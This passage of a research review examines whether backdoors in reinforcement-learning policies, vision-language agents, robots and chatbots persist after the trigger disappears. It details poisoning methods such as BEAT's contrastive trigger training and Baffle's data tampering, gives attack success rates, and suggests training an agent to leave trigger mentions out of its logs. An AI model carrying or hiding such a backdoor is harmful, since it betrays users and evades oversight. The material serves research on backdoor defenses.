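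The trigger changes three of the numbers in the state. The attack alternates between adjusting those numbers and adjusting the model, which makes the trigger easier for that model to recognize. When Dai and colleagues optimized the trigger first and the model afterward, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 71.9% to 50.7%.

| Model | ASR | Return without the trigger, compared with the clean model |
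|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 71.3% | 84.8% |
| Graph Decision Transformer | 63.1% | 94.7% |
| Decision ConvFormer | 81.4% | 94.8% |
| Average | 71.9% | 91.4% |

The averages combine very different results for different target actions. ASR was 97.9% when the target action set every component to 1, the upper end of its range, and 55.0% when it set the components to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.

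None of these figures measures persistence, because this ASR covers only the triggered step itself.

### Why changing the reward did little

Dai and colleagues also varied the reward paired with the target action during backdoor training. ASR and clean performance changed in much the same way whichever reward they used.

This result is a problem for the reward-switching method of Yang and colleagues. Their LSTM agent tried different routes and learned whichever one earned more after the trigger. A Decision Transformer instead learns to reproduce the actions in its recordings, without searching for better ones. Suppose a recording shows the robot turning right after the sticker, and the attacker changes the reward for that turn from +1 to −1. The network still learns to predict a right turn, but now given a lower return-to-go. To teach it to turn left, the attacker has to put left turns in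 the recordings.

Rewards could still matter if an attacker changed them on a larger scale. Users normally ask for a high return, so an attacker might get the network to imitate bad driving by relabeling whole episodes of it as high-return. The experiment changed only the reward tied to the target action, which may have altered the return-to-go too little to have that effect.

*BACKDOORL*'s imitation method doesn't depend on rewards, so it should transfer to a transformer more easily than methods that do. Decision Transformers are already trained with a form of behavioral cloning, so they can learn from recordings of a script that keeps losing after the trigger. The main new obstacle is the context window, which limits how long the network can directly connect the script's actions to the trigger.

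### Holding the target action for 15 steps

In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues did test persistence. They trained models to keep producing the target action for k steps after a one-step trigger. They report a combined score, the harmonic mean of ASR and benign task performance (BTP), the return without the trigger as a share of the clean model's:

score = 2 · ASR · BTP / (ASR + BTP).

| Steps after the trigger (k) | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2D |
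|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

The combined score gives only a minimum for ASR. BTP can't exceed 1 under their definition, so a combined score of C requires an ASR of at least C/(2 − C). With k = 15, ASR was therefore at least 79% for Hopper, 90% for Half-Cheetah and 95% for Walker2D.

These results are good for a one-step trigger, but the target action was an easy one, with every component set to 1. It is also unclear whether an attack counted as a success only if it produced the target action at all 15 steps, or whether one step was enough.

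The trigger stayed in the window throughout, so the models could have attended to it at every step. Dai and colleagues write that the backdoor deactivates once the trigger leaves the window, which limits the duration to fewer than 20 steps. That is consistent with K = 20, but they give no results beyond 15 steps. A model that has produced the same extreme action 15 times in a row seems a good candidate for latching, and a test at 25 or 40 steps would show whether the action continues after the trigger leaves the window.

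Another experiment measured how longer and repeated triggers affected the agent's return. Without a trigger, the backdoored agents earned 86.6% of a clean agent's return. One five-step trigger reduced this to 76.6%, and one ten-step trigger reduced it to 1.8%. Forcing the same action for ten steps may be enough to make a robot fall, after which it can't earn much whatever its policy does. The trigger also probably came early in the episode, since a robot attacked halfway through would normally have earned more than 1.8% by then.

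### Baffle: lasting damage without memory

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *BAFFLE*, attacked offline reinforcement learning, in which a user trains an agent on a downloaded dataset instead of letting it practice. Baffle is a policy-level attack, and the attacker only has to tamper with the data:

1. Train an agent on the dataset to earn as little reward as possible.
2. Pick 10% of the recorded steps and add a trigger to each state.
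3. Replace the recorded action with the one the bad agent would take.
4. Replace the reward with a high one, greater than 75% of the rewards in the dataset.

Without the trigger, the poisoned agents performed only 3.4% worse on average. When Gong and colleagues showed the trigger once, for 20 consecutive steps, average returns across nine training algorithms fell by 63.2% in Hopper, 53.9% in Half-Cheetah, 64.7% in Walker2D and 47.4% in a driving task. The same triggers had little effect on clean agents.

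The nine algorithms train policies that choose an action from the current state alone, so the agents could not remember the trigger. Yet most of the damage came after it ended. In Half-Cheetah, the poisoned agents normally averaged 3,847 points over 1,000 steps, or about 3.8 per step. The agent trained to do badly averaged about −0.4 per step. Twenty steps of equally bad behavior would lower the return by about 84 points, but the average return fell by 2,241. By this rough estimate, about 96% of the loss came after the trigger ended.

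That loss must come from the changed situation. The robot may have ended up on its back or in another position that the training data hardly covers. Timing also mattered. Showing the trigger for 20 single steps spread evenly over the episode reduced the Half-Cheetah return by only 12.9%. A robot can probably recover from one bad action more easily than from 20 in a row.

Judged by returns alone, Baffle would look like a backdoor that remembers its trigger.

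Dai and colleagues also tried Baffle's poisoning method on their transformers, with a fixed target action. Its ASR averaged 36.9%, even though it altered 10% of the training data. Baffle wasn't designed to force a particular action, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would change a transformer's longer-term goal.

Fine-tuning on clean data hardly helped policies backdoored by Baffle, whose triggered performance changed by between −0.9% and 8.1%, but it reduced TrojanTO's attack success rate to near zero in Half-Cheetah. Even so, the TrojanTO model's response to the trigger stayed fairly close to the target action. A backdoor added after training, using ten episodes, may be easier to remove than one the model learned from the start, but the studies used different models and measures.

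### State-space models bring back a fixed memory

Transformers become expensive as the window grows, because every token can attend to every earlier one. State-space models such as Mamba avoid this by compressing the history into a state of fixed size, as recurrent networks do. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, give the update as

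h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t), with A(t) = exp(Δ(t) A).

Here x(t) is the current token, h(t) is the state, and the model computes Δ(t) and B(t) from the token. A policy with this design would again have to store the trigger when it appears.

A(t) does the job of an LSTM's forget gate. For one entry of the state with A = −1, a Δ of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old value and a Δ of 3 keeps 5%. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) explains that a high Δ also gives the current token more influence. An LSTM has separate gates for keeping old information and writing new information, but in Mamba Δ affects both, so a strong write tends to erase what was there. To preserve a record of a sticker, the model needs a high Δ at step 12 and a low one afterward.

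Each Mamba layer computes Δ from its current input, not its own previous state, so it can't produce the kind of feedback that kept a single number at 0.96. A stored value can last a very long time if Δ stays close to zero, but the layer can't restore it once it has faded. A policy that receives its own past actions as input could still sustain a behavior through that feedback.

Le Mercier and colleagues exploited this tendency to overwrite by looking for short inputs that would erase the old contents of a Mamba language model's state. Each token that makes A(t) small shrinks whatever the model stored before, so a few in a row can remove nearly all of it. After one six-token sequence, hardly any trace of the earlier text remained in the first layer's state, which pointed in almost the same direction as when the model read the sequence alone (a cosine similarity of 0.997).

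They then tested whether Mamba could still use what it had read. It received the abstract of a scientific paper, a short phrase meant to overwrite its state, six other abstracts, and true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Mamba scored 0.242 without the phrase. Seven phrases lowered this score by 62% on average. But the starting score was low, and the five phrases with a statistically significant effect lowered accuracy by only 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points.

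SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, kept a nearly perfect score with every phrase. Jamba, a much larger model that combines Mamba layers with some attention layers, which can access earlier text directly, did too. Le Mercier and colleagues also tested whether Mamba was simply obeying a request to forget. A harmless phrase stating that the content was safe and would be kept lowered Mamba's score by 5.4 points, while a matching phrase stating that the content would be deleted lowered it by 7.5.

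The language models in this work had no backdoors, and the attack erases information instead of adding a lasting goal, so the results don't show that a brief trigger could control a Mamba policy for many steps. If anything, they suggest that a later input could erase the record of a trigger, either by accident or because a defender supplied it on purpose. The same input might also erase information the policy needs.

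Yarden and colleagues provide some evidence on what kind of trigger such a model could store. They gave two Mamba-2 language models a person's name, then a long phone book, and asked for that person's number. The models often failed, even though the name came first and identified which entry to look for. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

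The mark helped because each layer computes Δ from its representation of the current token. With the mark, that representation showed within one or two layers that the entry mattered. Without the mark, this took nearly ten layers, and Δ reflected it only several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number had already processed it without storing it. When Yarden and colleagues raised Δ by hand at the digits of the right number, accuracy became almost perfect.

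An orange sticker used as a trigger is like the marked entry, because the model can recognize it from one observation. The cloud scheduler's trigger is more like the unmarked entry, because it is a relation among four successive jobs. An attacker who controls training could teach the model to raise Δ at the right moment for either trigger, but the sticker should be easier to learn.

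## Evidence from agents built on vision-language and language models

Many recent agents use a pretrained language model as the policy. At each step, a program assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, a record of earlier steps and the latest observation, and the model writes the next action as text. If the observation includes an image, the agent needs a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images and text.

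An agent's designers decide how much of its history goes into the prompt. A trigger from step 12 may still be in the prompt word for word at step 40, or it may appear only in a summary. We need to know what the prompt contained after the trigger was gone to judge whether the agent remembers it.

### A household agent that switches when it sees a knife

The attack most like the grid-world backdoor comes from Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *BEAT*. Their agent works in a simulated home and follows an instruction, such as cleaning a room, until it sees a certain object. It then drops the instruction and pursues the attacker's goal. If t* is the first step at which the object is visible, the policy should be

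π(t) = π_benign if t < t*, and π_attack if t ≥ t*.

This rule does not require the object to stay visible. As the rule is written, the target behavior lasts until the episode ends, just as the variable m stays at 1 in the reward-switching method.

The agent receives the instruction, the current image and a text history of earlier steps. Zhan and colleagues left out earlier images because VLMs struggled to reason over long series of them. So once the trigger object is out of view, the agent has to rely on the text history to continue the backdoor behavior.

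The experiments used two benchmarks. In VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger is a kitchen knife, and the attacker wants the agent to put it on the sofa. The agent has 20 fairly basic actions, such as turning left or grasping an object. In EB-ALFRED, the trigger is a vase, and the attacker wants the agent to pick it up and drop it on the floor. Actions in this benchmark are higher-level, so a single one can find an object and go to it.

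### Training the plan and the switch

To collect examples of the attack, Zhan and colleagues let a VLM work on the user's task until the trigger object came into view. A rule-based program then took over and carried out the attacker's plan, much as the script in *BACKDOORL* switched to its losing policy. They kept the steps from the takeover onward and mixed them with recordings of ordinary tasks completed successfully. In the first training stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the recorded actions.

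Agents trained with this stage alone often switched at the wrong time, and the makeup of the dataset may explain why. The 156 knife recordings contain 1,533 steps, or about ten each, and only the first step of each recording requires the model to notice the knife. After that, the history already contains part of the attacker's plan, so the model can often predict the next action by continuing the plan. A model could therefore fit about 90% of the attack examples and still be poor at recognizing knives.

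OpenAI's GPT-4o may have had this problem. After supervised training it never completed the attack, because it hadn't learned the trigger steps. It started to succeed after further training on data with a high proportion of those steps. Zhan and colleagues attribute the initial failure to GPT-4o's safety training, which could also explain it.

Their second stage, contrastive trigger learning, concentrates on the moment of the switch. For each attack recording, they replayed the actions that led up to the trigger in the same scene with the object removed. This gave them two inputs with the same text history, one with the object in the image and one without. Training then taught the model to prefer the attacker's action for one image and the normal action for the other. It minimizes

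−log σ( β log [π(a_w)/π_ref(a_w)] − β log [π(a_l)/π_ref(a_l)] ) − α log π(a_w) / |a_w|.

Here a_w is the action the model should prefer, a_l is the other action, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from the first stage, and |a_w| is the length of the preferred action in tokens. All the probabilities depend on the history and the image. The σ term falls as the model shifts probability from a_l to a_w, relative to the frozen copy. The last term keeps the probability of a_w itself high, and α and β set the strength of the two effects.

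The pairs come only from the step at which the object first appears, so they teach the model when to switch behavior but not how to act in the steps that follow. An ablation supports this. Models that skipped the supervised stage switched at the right moment almost every time, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of at least 0.985. But they achieved the attacker's goal in 58.1% or 67.6% of triggered trials, depending on the amount of attack data, compared with 77.9% for the model trained with both stages.

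### How well the attack worked

Zhan and colleagues ran 100 trials with the trigger and 100 without it on each benchmark. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered trials that ended with the agent achieving the attacker's goal. A false activation is a trial in which the agent's written reasoning turned to the attack although no trigger had appeared.

| Model | Trigger | ASR, supervised only | ASR, both stages | False activations, supervised only | False activations, both stages |
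|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Knife | 47.6% | 77.9% | 7.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | Vase | 40.2% | 59.2% | 22.5% | 0% |
| InternVL3 8B | Knife | 46.5% | 74.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| InternVL3 8B | Vase | 69.0% | 80.8% | 81.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Knife | 32.4% | not tested | 10.0% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | Vase | 55.8% | not tested | 19.5% | not tested |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service didn't support the contrastive stage with images, so GPT-4o received only supervised training.

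The agents were much better at the attacker's task than at the user's. The attacker's task is the same every time, which probably makes it easier to learn. With both stages of training, the agents completed only 18% to 34% of ordinary tasks, but models trained only on ordinary tasks did no better. Zhan and colleagues suggest that contrastive training can improve normal performance, but the gains over those clean models were one to four percentage points in 100 trials and could easily be due to chance.

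When the researchers put knives in unfamiliar settings, such as bathrooms and gardens, the backdoor still activated 92.3% of the time. This is the rate of activation, not of completed plans.

A small amount of further training on ordinary tasks reduced the backdoor's attack success rate to zero, unlike in *BACKDOORL*. A safety instruction in the prompt only lowered the rate from 77.9% to 64.7%.

### How long did the agent have to remember?

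The highest ASR, 80.8%, is almost no evidence about memory because it comes from the vase task, where the recordings are very short. The 733 vase recordings contain 1,646 steps, or just over two each, about what it takes to pick up a vase and drop it. Successful attacks took 9.0 steps on average overall, but most of that length must come from the knife task, so the average makes the vase task look like a better test of persistence than it is.

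The knife task is longer, but Zhan and colleagues don't report how often the knife left the agent's view. In the plan, the agent first has to reach the knife, and walking toward an object will often keep it in view. After the agent grasps the knife, the prompt names the object in its hand at every step, so the word "knife" is still in the input even though the knife may no longer be in the image. A policy with no history could learn that an agent holding a knife should go to the sofa.

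So the second half of the plan could continue because the situation has changed. The agent needs history only between first seeing the knife and grasping it, and only if the knife disappears from the image during those steps.

The conversation history would be enough to carry the switch over such a gap. In the knife benchmark, the program discards each image after one step, so the agent has to write down what it sees. Those descriptions stay in the conversation, along with the agent's reasoning and actions. If the agent wrote at step 12 that it had seen a knife and was going to fetch it, it can still read that note at step 15.

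The household agent's record of the trigger is readable, unlike an LSTM's. The agent's reasoning can state in plain English that it has seen the trigger, and anyone who checks the log could find that statement. An attacker might try to train the agent to omit it, but the agent would then have less information to act on once the knife was out of view.

In many of the failed knife attacks, the agent switched to the attacker's goal but then moved or grasped badly and couldn't recover. Cloned policies often have this weakness, and it doesn't mean the agent had forgotten the goal. Zhan and colleagues suggest adding recordings that include such failures.

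A better test of memory would use a goal that doesn't involve the trigger. Suppose seeing a knife should make the agent go to the front door and open it. The experimenter could remove the knife from the simulation one step after the switch, so that neither the image nor the agent's hand showed any sign of it. If the agent still went to the door, the experimenter could delete every mention of the knife from the history and repeat the test.

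### Robot attacks whose trigger stays in the input

Some attacks on robots produce long sequences of target actions but don't require memory, because the trigger never goes away.

*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks on vision-language-action models and introduces a new one, BackdoorVLA. Its trigger combines a phrase in the user's instruction with an object in the scene, and is meant to make the robot carry out a whole sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. Across three models and four sets of simulated tasks, the robot completed the attacker's sequence 58.4% of the time on average, with results ranging from 10% to 100%. On a real robot arm, the rate was 50%.

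That is harder than making a robot fail or freeze, as earlier attacks mostly did. But Li and colleagues describe these policies as functions of the current image and instruction. The phrase is in the instruction at every step, and the object is normally in the scene, so the robot can detect the trigger again each time it chooses an action. Even a policy without memory could therefore complete the sequence.

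In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) trigger the attack with a small change to the robot's reading of its own joint positions, which they apply at every step, whatever the arm's real position. In two of their three versions, the attack also requires a particular word in the instruction, and a different word keeps the robot behaving normally despite the altered reading. Those two versions had success rates of 63% to 71%, and the suppressing word restored normal behavior in 86% to 95% of tests.

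The suppressing word resembles the OFF-trigger that Yang and colleagues proposed. However, it is in the instruction from the start, so the experiments don't test whether a robot already pursuing the attacker's goal can switch back.

Syeda and Elmahallawy also write that the attack "persists across the horizon." Their policy predicts 50 actions at a time, and in one task 66.7% or 75.9% of those actions matched the target, depending on the version. Because all 50 actions come from a single prediction, these figures measure consistency within that prediction, not whether the robot remembers anything when it makes the next one.

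Predicting actions in batches could still let a brief trigger have a longer effect. If a robot carries out all 50 actions in a batch before it looks at a new image, a trigger visible only when the robot requests the batch could control all 50. Neither study tested a trigger this short. The effect would not require memory, and it would end with the batch unless something else sustained the behavior.

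### A chain that needs a new trigger at every step

In *CHAIN-OF-TRIGGER*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor for shopping agents that depends on history but is designed not to persist by itself. The agent shops in WebShop, a simulated online store, and the attacker wants it to choose the most expensive item. The user's request contains the first trigger. Each later trigger is text on the page that the agent reaches by taking the previous malicious action.

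The model receives the request and the full history of its thoughts, actions and pages. It should take the k-th malicious action only if the k-th trigger has just appeared and all the earlier triggers appeared in the right order. If a trigger is missing, it should take a "rollback" action that stops the attack.

Qiu and colleagues tested a chain of three triggers on 393 shopping episodes with four language models. The table shows how often the models took the malicious action at the third step.

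| Triggers present | Malicious action at step 3 |
|---|---|
| All three | 95–100% |
| First and second, third missing | 0–1% |
| First and third, second missing | 0–1% |
| Second and third, first missing | 0–1% |

When the third trigger was missing, the attack stopped at once, even though the first two were still in the prompt. Three of the models took the rollback action at least 99% of the time, and the fourth did so 78% of the time. These results directly measure what happens without a current trigger. The target behavior ended because the attackers had trained the models to stop it.

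The last row is more relevant to memory. The models almost never attacked when the trigger from the original request was missing, even though the second and third triggers were present. Text from the start of the episode can therefore control an action two steps later with very few errors. However, the test was only three steps long, and the whole history was available to the models throughout.

The researchers also attacked a vision-language model. It again rarely acted on an incomplete chain, with a false activation rate of at most 4%. The success rate on the third action is less clear, because it is listed as 100% in a summary of the results but 75% in the detailed breakdown.

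### Conversations that go wrong after a certain point

In *Turn-Based Structural Triggers*, Lu, He and colleagues (2026) use the length of a conversation as the trigger. Their chatbots give eight normal replies, then the attacker's fixed response from the ninth onward. Across four models, the attack worked on 98.1% of the target turns, and 99.96% of the earlier replies stayed normal.

The model infers its position in the conversation from the markers that a chat program puts around each message, since it has no explicit turn counter. To check whether prompt length was the trigger instead, Lu and colleagues varied the amount of text before the ninth reply from about 1,800 to 3,900 tokens. The attack worked at least 96.9% of the time at every length, and a long prompt at the eighth turn almost never triggered it.

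The behavior lasts, but every reply after the eighth also satisfies the trigger condition, so the model never has to continue the behavior after the trigger is gone.

Xia, Shang and Zhang (2026) come closest to measuring persistence in conversations, in *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems*. They point out that a backdoor that succeeds on the first triggered reply may not affect later ones, because the user's next message changes the context. The user may object, hesitate or change the subject, and the model may return to its normal responses.

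Their main example is a chatbot for psychological counseling. The trigger is an expression a user might type in an ordinary message, and the attacker wants the chatbot to steer the user toward a particular intervention. In the simplest attack, the training dialogues contain one steered reply. In another, the chatbot follows a planned route toward the attacker's goal over three replies. The most elaborate version has 15 steered replies and allows the user's responses to vary, so that the chatbot learns to keep steering when the conversation doesn't go as planned.

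Xia and colleagues report that all three attacks succeeded on two language models and two sets of counseling dialogues, while mostly preserving normal performance. This is evidence about behavior after activation, which most work on language model backdoors ignores. But the chatbot's input is the dialogue so far, including the message with the trigger and the chatbot's own steered replies. Continued steering could come from either of these, or from a user who has started to go along with the advice.

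A conversation differs from a robot's corridor because the user also takes part in it. If a steered reply persuades the user to ask about the attacker's preferred intervention, even a clean chatbot would probably keep talking about it. As with the humanoids, letting a clean model take over after the first steered reply would show whether the conversation itself was sustaining the behavior.

### Records kept outside the prompt

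An attacker can also keep the record in a separate module. In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) used BERT, an older language model, to classify short texts and added a module that counts inputs containing a certain combination of trigger words. The module suppresses the backdoor until the count reaches a threshold, which was 500 in the main experiments. After that, triggered inputs received the attacker's label 98.7% to 100% of the time.

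The counter carries memory across many separate inputs, so shortening the prompt would not affect it. But an input without the trigger words gets a normal answer even after the count has passed 500, so the module delays the attack without making it outlast the trigger. Reloading the model also resets the count to zero. Like the flag in the *BACKDOORL* script, the counter is an explicit part of the program that a careful inspection could find.

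The notes that some agents keep between tasks can also serve as the record. In *EVOLVATTACK*, Zou, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to respond to a visual trigger only if the retrieved notes already included the attacker's chosen action. At first the notes were clean, and the trigger worked 0.5% of the time. Occasionally the agent took the malicious action anyway and saved it in its notes, which made the trigger more likely to work again. Within 100 interactions, the success rate passed 95%.

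But Zou and colleagues also trained the agent to behave normally when the notes are contaminated and the trigger is absent. The notes make the agent more responsive to future triggers, but they aren't meant to keep it misbehaving after a trigger disappears.

### What happens when the history is cut or summarized

A long prompt can serve much of the purpose of recurrent memory, but another part of the system can delete the prompt's contents. The last column of this table is inferred from each design, not measured.

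| Study | What holds the record | Trigger needed for each target action? | What could remove the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Text history and the object in hand | No, by design | Cutting the history before the agent grasps the object |
| Qiu and colleagues | Request and full history | Yes, a new one | Cutting the request or an earlier page |
| Lu and colleagues | Markers between messages | Yes, but it stays true | Dropping old turns |
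| Xia and colleagues | Dialogue so far | No, by design | Cutting the trigger and the steered replies |
| Ding and colleagues | Counter in the model's code | Yes | Reloading the model |
| Zou and colleagues | Saved notes | Yes | Deleting the notes |

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a VLM and keeps only its last ten turns of text. It sees the sticker at step 12, writes that down and sets off for the attacker's destination. The note drops out of the prompt at step 23, but by then the robot may have written ten times that it is heading there. Those turns can lead it to write the same plan again, just as past actions in a Decision Transformer's window could lead it to repeat them, so the plan can survive long after the sticker's description has gone.

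Truncation might therefore fail to end the attack. If the robot has an independent 50% chance of mentioning its destination in each turn, the chance that ten turns in a row omit it is about 0.1%. But most agent programs repeat the user's instruction in every prompt, so the robot would keep reading an instruction that contradicts its plan and might return to the original task. The attacker would have to train it to ignore the conflict.

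If the trigger is in the instruction itself, as in BackdoorVLA, cutting the history wouldn't touch it at all.

Summaries are less reliable for the attacker than full history because a short summary may leave out the attacker's goal. Suppose the program replaces the full history with a summary every 20 steps, and each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the goal. After five summaries, the goal survives with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%. Forget-gate values in an LSTM multiply in the same way, but they weaken a stored value gradually, whereas a summary either keeps the goal or drops it.

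Which model writes the summary also matters. A backdoored model summarizing its own work may describe the attacker's goal as its current task and pass it on. A separate, clean model might do the same if it simply reports what the agent is doing. But if the clean model is told to record progress on the user's instruction, a plan to carry a knife to the sofa would stand out.

The experiments provide only indirect evidence on these points. Zhan and colleagues used a full conversation for the knife task and a summarized history for the vase task, but the tasks also differ in length, actions and image labels. The attack worked with a summarized history on plans of about two steps. In the context-length test by Lu and colleagues, every prompt fit in the model's window, so no text was cut.

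The closest thing to a truncation test is the broken chain in WebShop, where removing the first trigger from the prompt reduced the rate of the third malicious action from at least 95% to 1% or less. However, Qiu and colleagues had trained their models to require every trigger, so an agent trained to continue after one trigger could respond very differently.

Lu and colleagues also tested changing the format of the history while keeping its content. When they replaced the speaker labels, the attack still worked at least 86% of the time. Rewriting the whole format, including the boundaries between messages, reduced its success to 4.6% on average, although every message was still there in the same order. It also cut scores on a general knowledge test by nearly half, for both the clean and backdoored models. The backdoor relied on how the program formatted the messages, so keeping their words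 in the prompt was not enough to preserve it.

A useful test of an attack like the one on the household agent would hold the task fixed and vary only the agent's history. After the trigger object has left the scene, researchers could run the same backdoored agent with its full history, its last few turns, a summary written by a clean model, or no history. Counting the target actions at each later step would measure how much the persistence of the backdoored behavior depends on what the agent can still read.
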